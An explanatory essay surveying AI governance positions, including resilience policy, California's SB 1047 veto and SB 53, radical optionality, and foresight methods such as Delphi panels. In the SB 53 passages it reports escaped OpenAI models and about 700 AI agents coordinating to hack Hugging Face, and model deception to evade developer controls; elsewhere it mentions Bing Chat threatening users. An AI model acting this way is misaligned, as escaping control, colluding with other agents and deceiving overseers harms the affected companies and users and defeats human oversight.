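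The law already covers many harmful uses. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material as examples, but still proposes a separate law for frontier AI. That law would apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. Rules for developers, unlike rules for uses, can cover what happens inside a company before anyone uses its product. Use-based rules also do little to deter someone already planning mass murder.

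### How resilience policy works

In the meantime, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) explains how this could work by dividing the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Limits on models act on the first two steps. Adaptation means taking the capability's spread as given and acting on the other three, by avoiding dangerous use, defending against the initial harm and remedying its effects.

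One of their cases is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. If the target is a power grid, the steps look like this:

| | What the measure tries to stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Avoid** | The group attempting an attack | International agreements to trace and prosecute attackers; better detection of intruders |
| **Defend** | The attack shutting down the grid | AI tools that find and fix weaknesses; networks for sharing warnings |
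| **Remedy** | The blackout killing people or ruining businesses | Backup power in hospitals; rehearsed plans for restarting the grid; compensation |

The effects of these measures multiply. Suppose a country faces 100 attempted attacks a year, 10% of them succeed, and each success does £10 million of damage. The expected loss is £100 million a year. If the country halves the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage per success, the loss falls to £12.5 million, so no single measure has to be very good. But if cheap AI then multiplies the number of attempts by ten, the loss rises to £125 million, so defenders have to keep improving.

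Kapoor and Narayanan think the history of computer security shows that society can respond to harms as they appear. When worms began spreading across the internet, companies paid people to report weaknesses, improved their software and installed fixes faster. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Programs that find flaws far faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders have made good use of them. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition was rough and that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They also expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

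Resilience is least useful against harms that nobody can repair. Bernardi and colleagues also consider a society that gradually hands its important decisions to AI systems. Their suggested remedies include removing harmful systems from power, which works only while people still can. Extinction has no remedy, so society would have to rely entirely on avoidance and defence.

Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to limits on models. They recommend staged release, in which a developer gives a few users access before the general public, because it gives everyone else time to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan are more sceptical of limits. They think restrictions can delay access by a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. A few months could still help a hospital that has software to repair, and Kapoor and Narayanan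 accept that evaluations before release, done well, could give defenders more time.

They oppose "extraordinary" intervention, which they identify by three features. It restricts people because of expected harm, places the burden on people who are not directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses the normal process of making law. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. An order with all three features came within weeks. On 12 June 2026, as Graylin and Rosenwasser recount, the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, citing a possible way around the models' cyber safeguards.

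Resilience has a political weakness, which Kapoor and Narayanan admit. Legislators have to fund it and many agencies have to cooperate, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order. They describe the US government's record on resilience as underwhelming. A government that neither restricts AI nor pays for these defences is following only the cheaper part of their advice. Funding the defences is also a form of anticipatory governance, since somebody must decide which hospitals to protect before an attack comes.

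### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024 California's governor demanded evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off models under their direct control. The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety.

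Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", so he was not defending waiting in the strict sense. He objected that the bill was not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and capabilities, which presumably means a study of where they are heading. But he did not say who should carry out the analysis or what it would have to find, so the same objection could be used to reject any bill.

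Newsom also objected to the bill's choice of systems to cover. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as expensive ones, and that the bill imposed strict standards on large systems even when they performed basic functions. Both points are reasonable, but the first implies that the bill should have covered more small models, and the second that it should have covered fewer harmless uses of large ones.

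In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the veto hard to reconcile with Newsom's statement that developers must adopt safety protocols. He read the bill as mainly requiring anyone who spent $100 million on a model to choose, publish and follow such protocols. His summary omits a stricter provision, which barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law centred on transparency.

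### Who produces the evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, cite the veto as one of several calls to hold AI regulation to a high standard of evidence. They argue that the supply of evidence is biased, so a government that waits for proof will systematically neglect some risks, though they do not oppose using evidence.

Much of the relevant evidence belongs to the companies that regulation would bind. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, though other researchers could have learned from one. Companies can also influence outside research by funding or employing academics. Casper and colleagues point out that a prominent 2024 call for evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had commercial ties that the article did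 not disclose. These ties do not make the article wrong, but policymakers should have been told about them.

A company's own emails can show in court that it knew about a danger, so lawyers advise companies to be careful about what engineers write down. Without a duty to document risks, the threat of liability can therefore discourage a company from producing the evidence that courts and regulators depend on. This is a particular problem for supporters of waiting, who rely on liability to keep companies careful.

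Some harms are also easier to study than others. Researchers can readily find openly hostile statements about a group in a model's output, and developers can train the model to stop making them, but subtler biases in how it describes people often remain. An unprecedented disaster leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it broke apart on the tenth, and those successes had encouraged engineers to neglect warnings.

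Casper and colleagues compare the present debate with the campaigns over tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action. In each case, industry promoted research that cast doubt on the danger and cited that doubt as a reason to delay. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run such a campaign, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

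The comparison shows how people with something to sell can abuse a demand for proof, but it does not show that the demand is always wrong. Casper and colleagues chose two cases in which the danger was real. Someone could have made the same demand about genetically modified crops, and the evidence so far would have supported them. Tobacco is also an imperfect parallel, because by 1965 smoking had already killed a great many people and the US Surgeon General had concluded that it caused lung cancer. A fair standard of evidence would have justified action, but the industry kept raising the standard. Global warming is closer to advanced AI, since scientists predicted much of the damage before they could detect it.

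### What survives of the case for waiting

Casper and colleagues' position is compatible with much of the case for waiting, because they distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does in the food industry, while process regulation limits how they do it, as a requirement for nutrition labels does. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing knowledge.

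Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Supporters of waiting might object that these measures are burdensome or will lead to stricter rules later. They answer that major developers have already promised to carry out some of the most demanding ones. If the information persuades legislators to adopt stricter rules, that is how evidence-based policy should work.

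Narayanan and Kapoor support many of the same measures, including transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, so their version of waiting largely withstands the criticism. Their case for resilience does too, because it does not depend on proving that AI in particular is dangerous. Rules on how AI is used also remain sensible for familiar harms such as fraud, where victims can come forward and courts know how to handle the cases.

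A rule that forbids any intervention before actual harm is much worse. The public would have to prove a danger with evidence that companies control and may have reason not to collect. The rule also works only if the first serious harm is small enough to learn from. That is a fair assumption for most products, including most uses of AI, but for an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control, the rule would allow intervention only after the catastrophe had happened.

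## The case for gathering evidence and keeping options open

Before AI causes serious harm, governments can focus on learning about the technology and preparing to regulate it, which would not restrict developers much. People who take this middle position agree with supporters of waiting that nobody yet knows which restrictions would work. But they think a government that starts preparing only when the danger is obvious will be too late.

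### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give the most developed version of this position. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate competently later. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did might arrive within ten years.
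2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how best to govern it.
3. It will matter for national security, so governments will have to oversee it to some degree.
4. Building institutions that can do this takes years.

The third premise is Winter and Bullock's answer to permissionless innovation. They think overregulating nuclear power did great damage, but they point out that nobody wants private individuals to be free to buy nuclear weapons. The fourth premise explains why preparation cannot wait. For example, most measures in the SAFE AI Act, drafted in December 2026, would take effect only after 18 months.

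Winter and Bullock's case against early restrictions rests on governments' poor record of predicting technology. In 1992, for example, Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer soon made it mostly obsolete. This statute shows how early rules can fail, but one example is weak evidence that they usually do. Winter and Bullock use "anticipatory governance" to mean writing rules ahead of a technology, and they reject it. Their own proposal also counts as anticipatory governance if the term includes preparation, and they admit that it too relies on some predictions.

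Winter and Bullock's proposal is "radical" because it would devote almost unlimited money, effort and political capital to preparation. They argue that even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition justifies this. Their reasoning resembles the argument from small probabilities of enormous losses, which they find inconclusive when supporters of precaution make it. They can reply that a wasted budget does less damage than a mistaken ban. But experts and political attention are scarce too, and whatever a government uses on AI is unavailable for other dangers, such as pandemics.

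### What governments would do now

The first priority is information. Transparency requirements make companies publish facts that academics and campaigners can check, while reporting requirements make them give more sensitive details to a government office in confidence. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that would have covered developers' safety test results and protections against theft. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Once requirements like these are working, Winter and Bullock would add audits to check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.

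Employees may know about dangers that no reporting form covers. Whistleblower laws often protect people who report illegal conduct, but releasing a dangerous model may be legal. Winter and Bullock give the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Releasing a model like that without warning could have done serious harm and would probably have been legal. Winter and Bullock support the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that would protect employees who tell the government about "substantial and specific" dangers.

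Governments also need staff who can understand what companies send them, but private salaries can be many times higher than public ones. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of outside experts for officials to call on in an emergency. They also suggest writing CAISI, the federal office that tests AI models, into law, giving it more money, since its British counterpart gets roughly ten times as much, and subsidising independent testers such as METR and Apollo Research.

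Laboratory security keeps options open more directly. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability before release can hold the model back, but this achieves little if somebody has already stolen its weights, the numbers needed to run it. Winter and Bullock want the government to write detailed security standards and make compliance a condition of federal grants and contracts.

Winter and Bullock also want rules that officials can change easily. SB 1047's threshold of $100 million in training costs would soon have been out of date. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. California would have needed a new law to lower the threshold, whereas an agency could have changed it much faster. Agencies are less accountable to voters than legislatures, so Winter and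 Bullock would limit what an agency may decide and have elected officials supervise it.

Finally, they oppose an early federal override of state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most such laws for up to ten years. Congress passes few laws (only 27 in 2023), so a mistaken override would be hard to reverse, and Congress might never replace the state laws it removed. Winter and Bullock would override state rules only when Congress has decided on a federal approach. By contrast, the Trump administration created a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

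### The California Report

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for lacking an empirical analysis, he asked a group of experts to produce one. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025). The experts think a government can act on evidence beyond observed harms, including simulations, the history of other technologies, and adversarial tests, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave. Medicine can insist on randomised trials because its science is mature, but AI does not yet have a rigorous science of evaluation.

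Because evidence is still limited, Bommasani and colleagues recommend "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that produce the knowledge needed to write later ones. This is close to Casper and colleagues' argument for process regulation. The main tools are requirements to publish information, independent evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents. Bommasani and colleagues call their approach "trust but verify". Companies know the most about their models, so the government trusts them to design their own safety practices, and an independent party checks their claims.

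The California Report did not endorse any bill, but it soon influenced SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, expanded SB 53 from a smaller bill in July 2025 and credited the report's approach in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill that September.

### What SB 53 requires

The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two groups of companies. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting its affiliates.

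| | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Publish a safety framework and follow it** | No | Yes |
| **Publish basic facts about each new model** | Yes | Yes |
| **Publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments** | No | Yes |
| **Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use** | No | Yes |
| **Report critical safety incidents** | Yes | Yes |
| **Refrain from punishing protected whistleblowers** | Yes | Yes |
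| **Pay civil penalties for breaking the publication and reporting rules** | No | Yes |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards they apply, how they protect the weights and how they manage models used only internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of this. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. But a large developer must follow its framework, so promises that used to be voluntary become legal duties. This gives companies some reason to promise less. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which may discourage it from quietly weakening its commitments.

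**Which incidents they report.** The law calls a risk catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Developers must report four kinds of event:

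- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

The deadline is 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from January 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised summary each year.

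The new whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a danger must rely on older California law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces the narrow coverage to late amendments. The protection is fairly strong for those it covers. For example, if an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

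Under SB 53, only the state attorney general can sue for civil penalties. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The law does not let the state stop a release, even if the developer's own assessment shows that the model is dangerous.

### The first year

SB 53 faced its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 AI agents found a message board where agents were coordinating, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A state emergency official, Jonathan Snow, told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

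The definitions explain why. Nobody died or was injured, and there is no sign of damage approaching $1 billion. The clause on deception might have applied, and LawAI considers it "far from clear" whether California, New York or Illinois law required disclosure. The public found out because OpenAI and outside investigators published the details. If OpenAI had only filed a confidential report, Californians would have had to wait until 2027 for an anonymised summary.

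Three of SB 53's four categories of reportable incidents require harm to have happened already, which is a serious flaw in a law meant to produce evidence. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because they can learn from them before anyone dies. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI later asked the state to strengthen the law. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

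The law's annual review may not fix the problem. The California Department of Technology must recommend updates by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of frontier models and their developers, not to the definition of an incident. It also stopped accepting public comments in June, before the hack. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update the definitions directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The final version leaves that to the Legislature, whose slow process Winter and Bullock warn about.

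The publication duties let outsiders check whether companies keep their commitments. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released its Astra model without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that this may have broken SB 53. The Midas Project cannot sue for penalties itself. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had already quoted Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough", and warned that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

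*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, calls California's SB 53 "a critical first step". It notes that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented concerns. It recommends that California strengthen independent evaluation, make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

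The study's lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California Report, and Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, had called SB 53 a blueprint for measures that generate evidence. Because the study is not an outside audit, its criticisms are more persuasive than its praise.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. CSIS finds that New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident but does not protect whistleblowers. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits, which California and New York legislators considered but dropped. Illinois may show whether mandatory audits catch problems that companies miss or do not disclose. Even the free-market American Enterprise Institute, in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than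 detailed rules can.

### Whether information is enough

Supporters of restriction object that information does not stop harm. A report filed 15 days after someone released an engineered virus would be nearly useless. In September, legislators from California, New York and Illinois called the Hugging Face hack a "warning shot" and responded by asking companies to agree on a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

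Winter and Bullock expect that governments may have to go beyond gathering information and impose real restrictions if transformative AI is imminent and dire risks are appearing. Bullock (2026) accepts that someone confident in the benefits of restriction can reasonably want more than radical optionality, but thinks that person should still prefer it to the status quo. Winter and Bullock add that a treaty banning frontier AI has no realistic chance of becoming law soon.

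The political argument has weakened since they made it in April. By December, members of Congress were proposing bills that would let officials block dangerous models, although none had passed. The argument also depends on a modest law not replacing a stronger one. Legislators who have passed a transparency law may feel they have dealt with the problem. So far that does not seem to have happened, since Illinois added audits and the December bills go further than any of the state laws.

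A harder problem is recognising when to use the option. Winter and Bullock would regulate once it "becomes clear" that regulation is necessary, but they do not say who should decide or how much evidence would be enough. This is worrying because, as they point out themselves, institutions often fail to notice exponential growth. The International Energy Agency, for example, predicted for over a decade that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while the industry kept growing at about 25% a year. If AI systems begin to improve their successors without human involvement, a clear warning might come only shortly before an irreversible mistake.

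Winter and Bullock answer that a government with good information and experienced staff will notice problems sooner and respond more competently. That is probably true, but it would only shorten the delay, and officials who receive a warning can still disagree about what it means or fail to act. As one kind of flexible regulation, they mention conditional rules, which take effect when a specified event occurs. Such rules seem more important to their strategy than they acknowledge, because the rules would settle part of the decision before the emergency. How long it is worth keeping the option open also depends on how quickly evidence arrives and how much damage could happen in the meantime.

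### Whether governments will misuse the capacity

Libertarians have the opposite worry, that an agency able to regulate will find reasons to do so. Winter and Bullock compare this to giving the government a hammer and hoping it does not imagine nails. They concede that abuse is possible and rely on elected officials to supervise the agencies. They also argue that most of their measures provide little power to coerce anyone. For example, skill at testing models does not give an office the authority to shut down a company.

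Keeping officials ignorant would not necessarily restrain them either. Bullock thinks that if the public demands action after a frightening incident, companies might prefer a government that can respond in a targeted way. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order, which denied foreign nationals access to Anthropic's best models, gives this view some support. The department had no new AI law to rely on, and it used export controls, which are imprecise. A better-informed department might have chosen a narrower measure, though it might also have issued the same order.

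Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposal because the government could abuse them. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government misused powers meant for wartime emergencies and foreign adversaries to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. But they admit that the government might need the same powers in a real emergency, for example to force a company to change a dangerous model. Leaving these powers out makes abuse less likely but gives the government fewer options in an emergency.

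Government would still need its own capacity under a system of private regulators, because it would have to decide which of them were competent. The three bills of December 2026 would combine public capacity with the power to block a model. A libertarian could say that building capacity has led to coercive power, as predicted. Winter and Bullock could reply that governments should reconsider when the evidence changes, and that it had changed a good deal by December.

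## The case for organised foresight and public participation

Keeping options open helps only if someone notices in time that a government needs to use them. Supporters of organised foresight want officials, scientists and the public to explore possible futures regularly, so that fewer developments surprise them and more people have a say in where a technology goes. The researchers who developed anticipatory governance meant something broader than the early rules that Winter and Bullock reject, and many of them distrust predictions as much as Winter and Bullock do.

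### Foresight, engagement and integration

The political scientist David Guston worked out the best-known version while studying nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Guston's *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) defines it as a capacity, spread through society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, explains the three abilities that make up this capacity:

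- Foresight means describing several plausible futures and discussing them.
- Engagement means a two-way exchange between researchers and the public about what each of them values.
- Integration means that social scientists work alongside natural scientists and engineers in the laboratory, while the engineers are still choosing what to build.

Guston connects anticipation with "capacity" rather than prediction. The word "anticipation" comes from the Latin for taking hold of something beforehand. A hospital that rehearses for emergencies becomes better at handling them without knowing which one will come. Guston also worries that people will treat a single predicted future as a goal, whereas they can choose between several plausible ones.

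This approach avoids arguments about whose forecast is right, but a government given five plausible futures without probabilities still can't tell which of them deserves most of its budget.

Guston's centre at Arizona State University tried all three activities, with $6.2 million from the US National Science Foundation for 2005–2010. Its staff wrote short scenes about future technologies and asked scientists to remove the technical mistakes. In 2008 they ran a National Citizens' Technology Forum at six places across the United States, where ordinary people discussed using nanotechnology to enhance human abilities. They also trained ten doctoral students to carry out twenty studies inside laboratories, where the students asked scientists about the social side of their work while they were doing it.

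Guston argues that these activities depend on one another. Citizens need scenarios to discuss, scenario writers need scientists to check their work, and social scientists in a laboratory need to know what the public cares about. That makes the approach expensive, and Guston warned in 2010 that American funding for it was due to end.

### The OECD's five elements

The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) turned similar ideas into advice for governments. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) explains what each of the framework's five elements means for AI.

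| Element | What it means for AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Guiding values** | Agree on principles and apply them at every stage, from design to use | The OECD AI Principles, which 42 countries adopted in 2019 |
| **Strategic intelligence** | Track what is going wrong now and explore what could happen later | A monitor that uses machine learning to find AI incidents in the news |
| **Stakeholder engagement** | Inform, consult or work with the people affected | Public consultations on how to classify AI systems |
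| **Agile regulation** | Test rules and revise them as the technology changes | Norway's regulatory sandbox for AI projects that use personal data |
| **International cooperation** | Make national rules compatible | A shared definition of an AI system |

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets a firm test a product for a limited time, typically about six months, and waives some of the usual rules. The firm gets to market faster, and the regulator learns whether the rules need to change. If the safeguards are poor, consumers bear the risk.

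The incident monitor is the most obviously useful of these tools for advanced AI, but it relies on press reports, so it misses accidents that companies keep quiet. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that its data are probably incomplete and describe plans to add court rulings and reports from the public.

An OECD expert group studied AI's longer-term effects by reviewing the literature, holding discussions and consulting the public. It identified 21 possible benefits, 38 possible risks and 66 possible policies, then picked out the most important. Even the shorter list of policies is very general. It includes clearer rules on liability, limits on some "red line" uses and more research on safety, and people holding almost any of the five positions in this debate could accept most of it.

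*Steering AI's Future* mainly surveys what the OECD and its members already do, so it illustrates the framework without testing it. The OECD notes that where regulation is already under way, as in AI, governments may mostly need to fill gaps and coordinate.

### How the methods work

Horizon scanning is a search for early signs of change. The people doing it look for weak signals (developments that are still small or ambiguous), for trends in neighbouring fields, and for unlikely events that would have large effects. Zable and Verhulst (2026), in *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI*, describe a recent scan in unusual detail. They brought together 19 senior specialists for two workshops in 2025 and 2026, each with three phases:

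1. Participants named developments that they thought were emerging or underrated, without a list to prompt them.
2. They discussed what was driving each development and whether it would last.
3. They tested each one against their own experience, looking for counter-examples.

One participant described a navigation app in Taiwan that showed accurate countdowns for red lights. The official timings were on a protected government network, but the company had worked them out from the movements of its users' vehicles. This suggested that rules about who may see a dataset do little when AI can infer its contents.

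Zable and Verhulst then kept the developments that came up in both workshops and from several kinds of institution, and merged them into seven signals. This limits the influence of any one person's preoccupations, but it also seems likely to discard the most valuable weak signals, those that only one participant has noticed. Several of the seven, such as the growing fragmentation of data rules between countries, were already fairly well known.

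Scanning takes a lot of reading, and most foresight practitioners now use AI for it, according to a survey of 167 of them in the OECD and World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight*.

Scenario planners consider what might happen and work out how a decision would turn out. Pierre Wack, who led this work at the oil company Shell, gave the reason for it in 1985: "Forecasts fail you just when you would need them most" (quoted by the OECD). Most forecasts extend a trend, so they are usually right until the trend breaks.

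In a common version of scenario planning, a team picks a decision, lists the forces that could affect it, and selects two that are both important and very uncertain. For a government considering AI licences, these might be how fast models improve and whether anyone can download the best ones. Combining two possible outcomes for each force gives four futures. The team writes a story about each future and asks how well licensing would work in it. Licensing might work well if progress is slow and a few companies hold the best models, and badly if progress is fast and the models are free to download. Backup power for hospitals would help in all four futures, so the government could start with that.

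The method is only as good as the futures the team chooses. A team that wrote those four stories in 2023 could easily have missed the possibility of a model escaping during testing, before anyone has applied for a licence or downloaded anything.

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, collects expert judgement without a meeting. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, the organisers send back a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts may then revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with somebody eminent. The organisers of a classic Delphi repeat this process until the answers converge, while those of a policy Delphi aim to map the disagreements and the full range of options, because a policy question may have no single correct answer.

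Citizens' assemblies involve non-experts chosen by lot, usually with adjustments so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. Members hear from and question specialists and campaigners on different sides, deliberate in small groups, and vote on recommendations. The results show what such a group thinks after several days of learning and argument, which an ordinary opinion survey does not measure. Assemblies are expensive and involve few people, and the organisers influence which specialists the members hear.

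### A policy Delphi on European AI

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a policy Delphi to study the future of AI governance in the European Union. They tested their questions at a meeting of experts in Brussels and then invited 203 specialists, of whom 29 took part: ten from think tanks and campaigning groups, nine academics, seven EU policymakers and three people from industry. The first round ran from 16 April to 7 May 2024 and received 22 responses. The second ran from 28 May to 18 June and received 19, including 12 from people who had answered in the first round.

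In the first round, participants rated statements about the future twice on a scale from 1 to 5, once for how probable they were and once for how desirable. These are some of the average ratings:

| Statement | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| The EU's AI Office will become a powerful enforcement agency within five years | 3.2 | 3.9 |
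| Robust global governance of AI will exist by the end of the decade | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| The EU will set up new ways for citizens to participate, such as citizen panels | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Safety concerns will lead to severe restrictions on larger models in the next few years | 2.7 | 3.3 |

Ojanen and colleagues call their main result a "desirability-probability gap", meaning that the experts most wanted global governance and public participation but doubted that either would happen. The gap is real, but the conclusion is worded a bit too strongly, because both policies scored close to 3 for probability, which meant "neutral" on this scale. The experts thought severe restrictions on large models were even less likely.

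Support for public participation also weakened when the experts had to rank it against four other priorities for AI governance. They put it last, although the averages were close together. One participant thought it more important to define the mechanisms that citizens' views would feed into.

In the second round, which covered policy choices, the experts rated six ways of keeping the EU's AI Act up to date. Money and staff for enforcement came first, at 4.4 out of 5. Regulatory sandboxes came last, at 3.4, and standards written with industry scored only slightly higher. Four fifths of the experts also opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation. The OECD, by contrast, presents sandboxes and standards as central tools of agile regulation. But only one person from industry answered the second round, and a panel with more company lawyers might have rated these tools higher.

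The panel was also less worried about frontier AI than many people in this debate. Asked to choose up to three main risks to democratic societies, 12 of 22 participants chose the concentration of power in AI companies and 5 chose the safety and security of advanced systems. The question's focus on democracy partly explains this, but several participants also said they were more concerned about near-term harms than about extinction.

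Ojanen and colleagues departed from the usual Delphi method. They did not give participants the full results of the first round or ask them to revise their answers, and they let new people join for the second. They had a legitimate aim, which was to gather as many perspectives as possible, but these changes made the exercise more like two linked surveys with plenty of room for comments. The results therefore cannot show whether the experts would have changed their minds after reading one another's reasons, which is much of the purpose of a Delphi.

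The panel study was also slow. Ojanen and colleagues published the results in December 2025, about 18 months after the second round closed. By then the European Commission had proposed to simplify its digital laws, including the AI Act, and Ojanen and colleagues feared this would take enforcement tools away from the authorities the panel had wanted to strengthen.

### The objection to speculative ethics

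In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) argues that much of this discussion of the future rests on a trick. A writer begins with a true and harmless statement about a possibility, such as "if we could conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment is like murder". The writer then drops the "if" and treats the remote possibility as a present fact that demands action, so anybody who doubts the research is accused of letting people die.

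Nordmann compares speculative ethics with the claim that much of the Netherlands will be under water if current warming continues. People examine the condition in the climate claim by asking whether the trend is real and what could stop it, but in speculative ethics they skip that step and go straight to the consequences.

Nordmann argues that the trick does harm because ethical concern is scarce. A committee that discusses immortality has less time for the toxicity of particles that factories already produce. Nordmann also finds it paternalistic to judge a transformed future by present values, since the people living in it would have grown up with the technology and might see it differently.

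Much of this applies to AI, where people do sometimes move from "superintelligence might be possible" to "superintelligence is coming" without an argument. But one of Nordmann's examples shows the danger of dismissing a future because it sounds incredible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that assuming there would be no human-level AI by 2050 was a big assumption that could well be false. Nordmann thought this took the possibility seriously merely because nobody could rule it out. By late 2026, Bostrom's caution looked much more reasonable than Nordmann's disbelief.

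The claim about scarcity also leaves out the size of the harm, since a large enough disaster can deserve attention even when it is unlikely. The argument from paternalism is weak when the risk is extinction, because nobody would be left to disagree.

In a later paper on anticipatory governance, *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann argues that people can prepare without knowing anything about the future. Physics students were asked to run across a basketball court and drop a ball on a marked spot. They often let go directly above the spot and missed, although they knew the law of inertia, while basketball players can do it without knowing the physics. Nordmann adds that policymakers who were busy imagining future energy technologies failed to notice fracking, which was an old idea.

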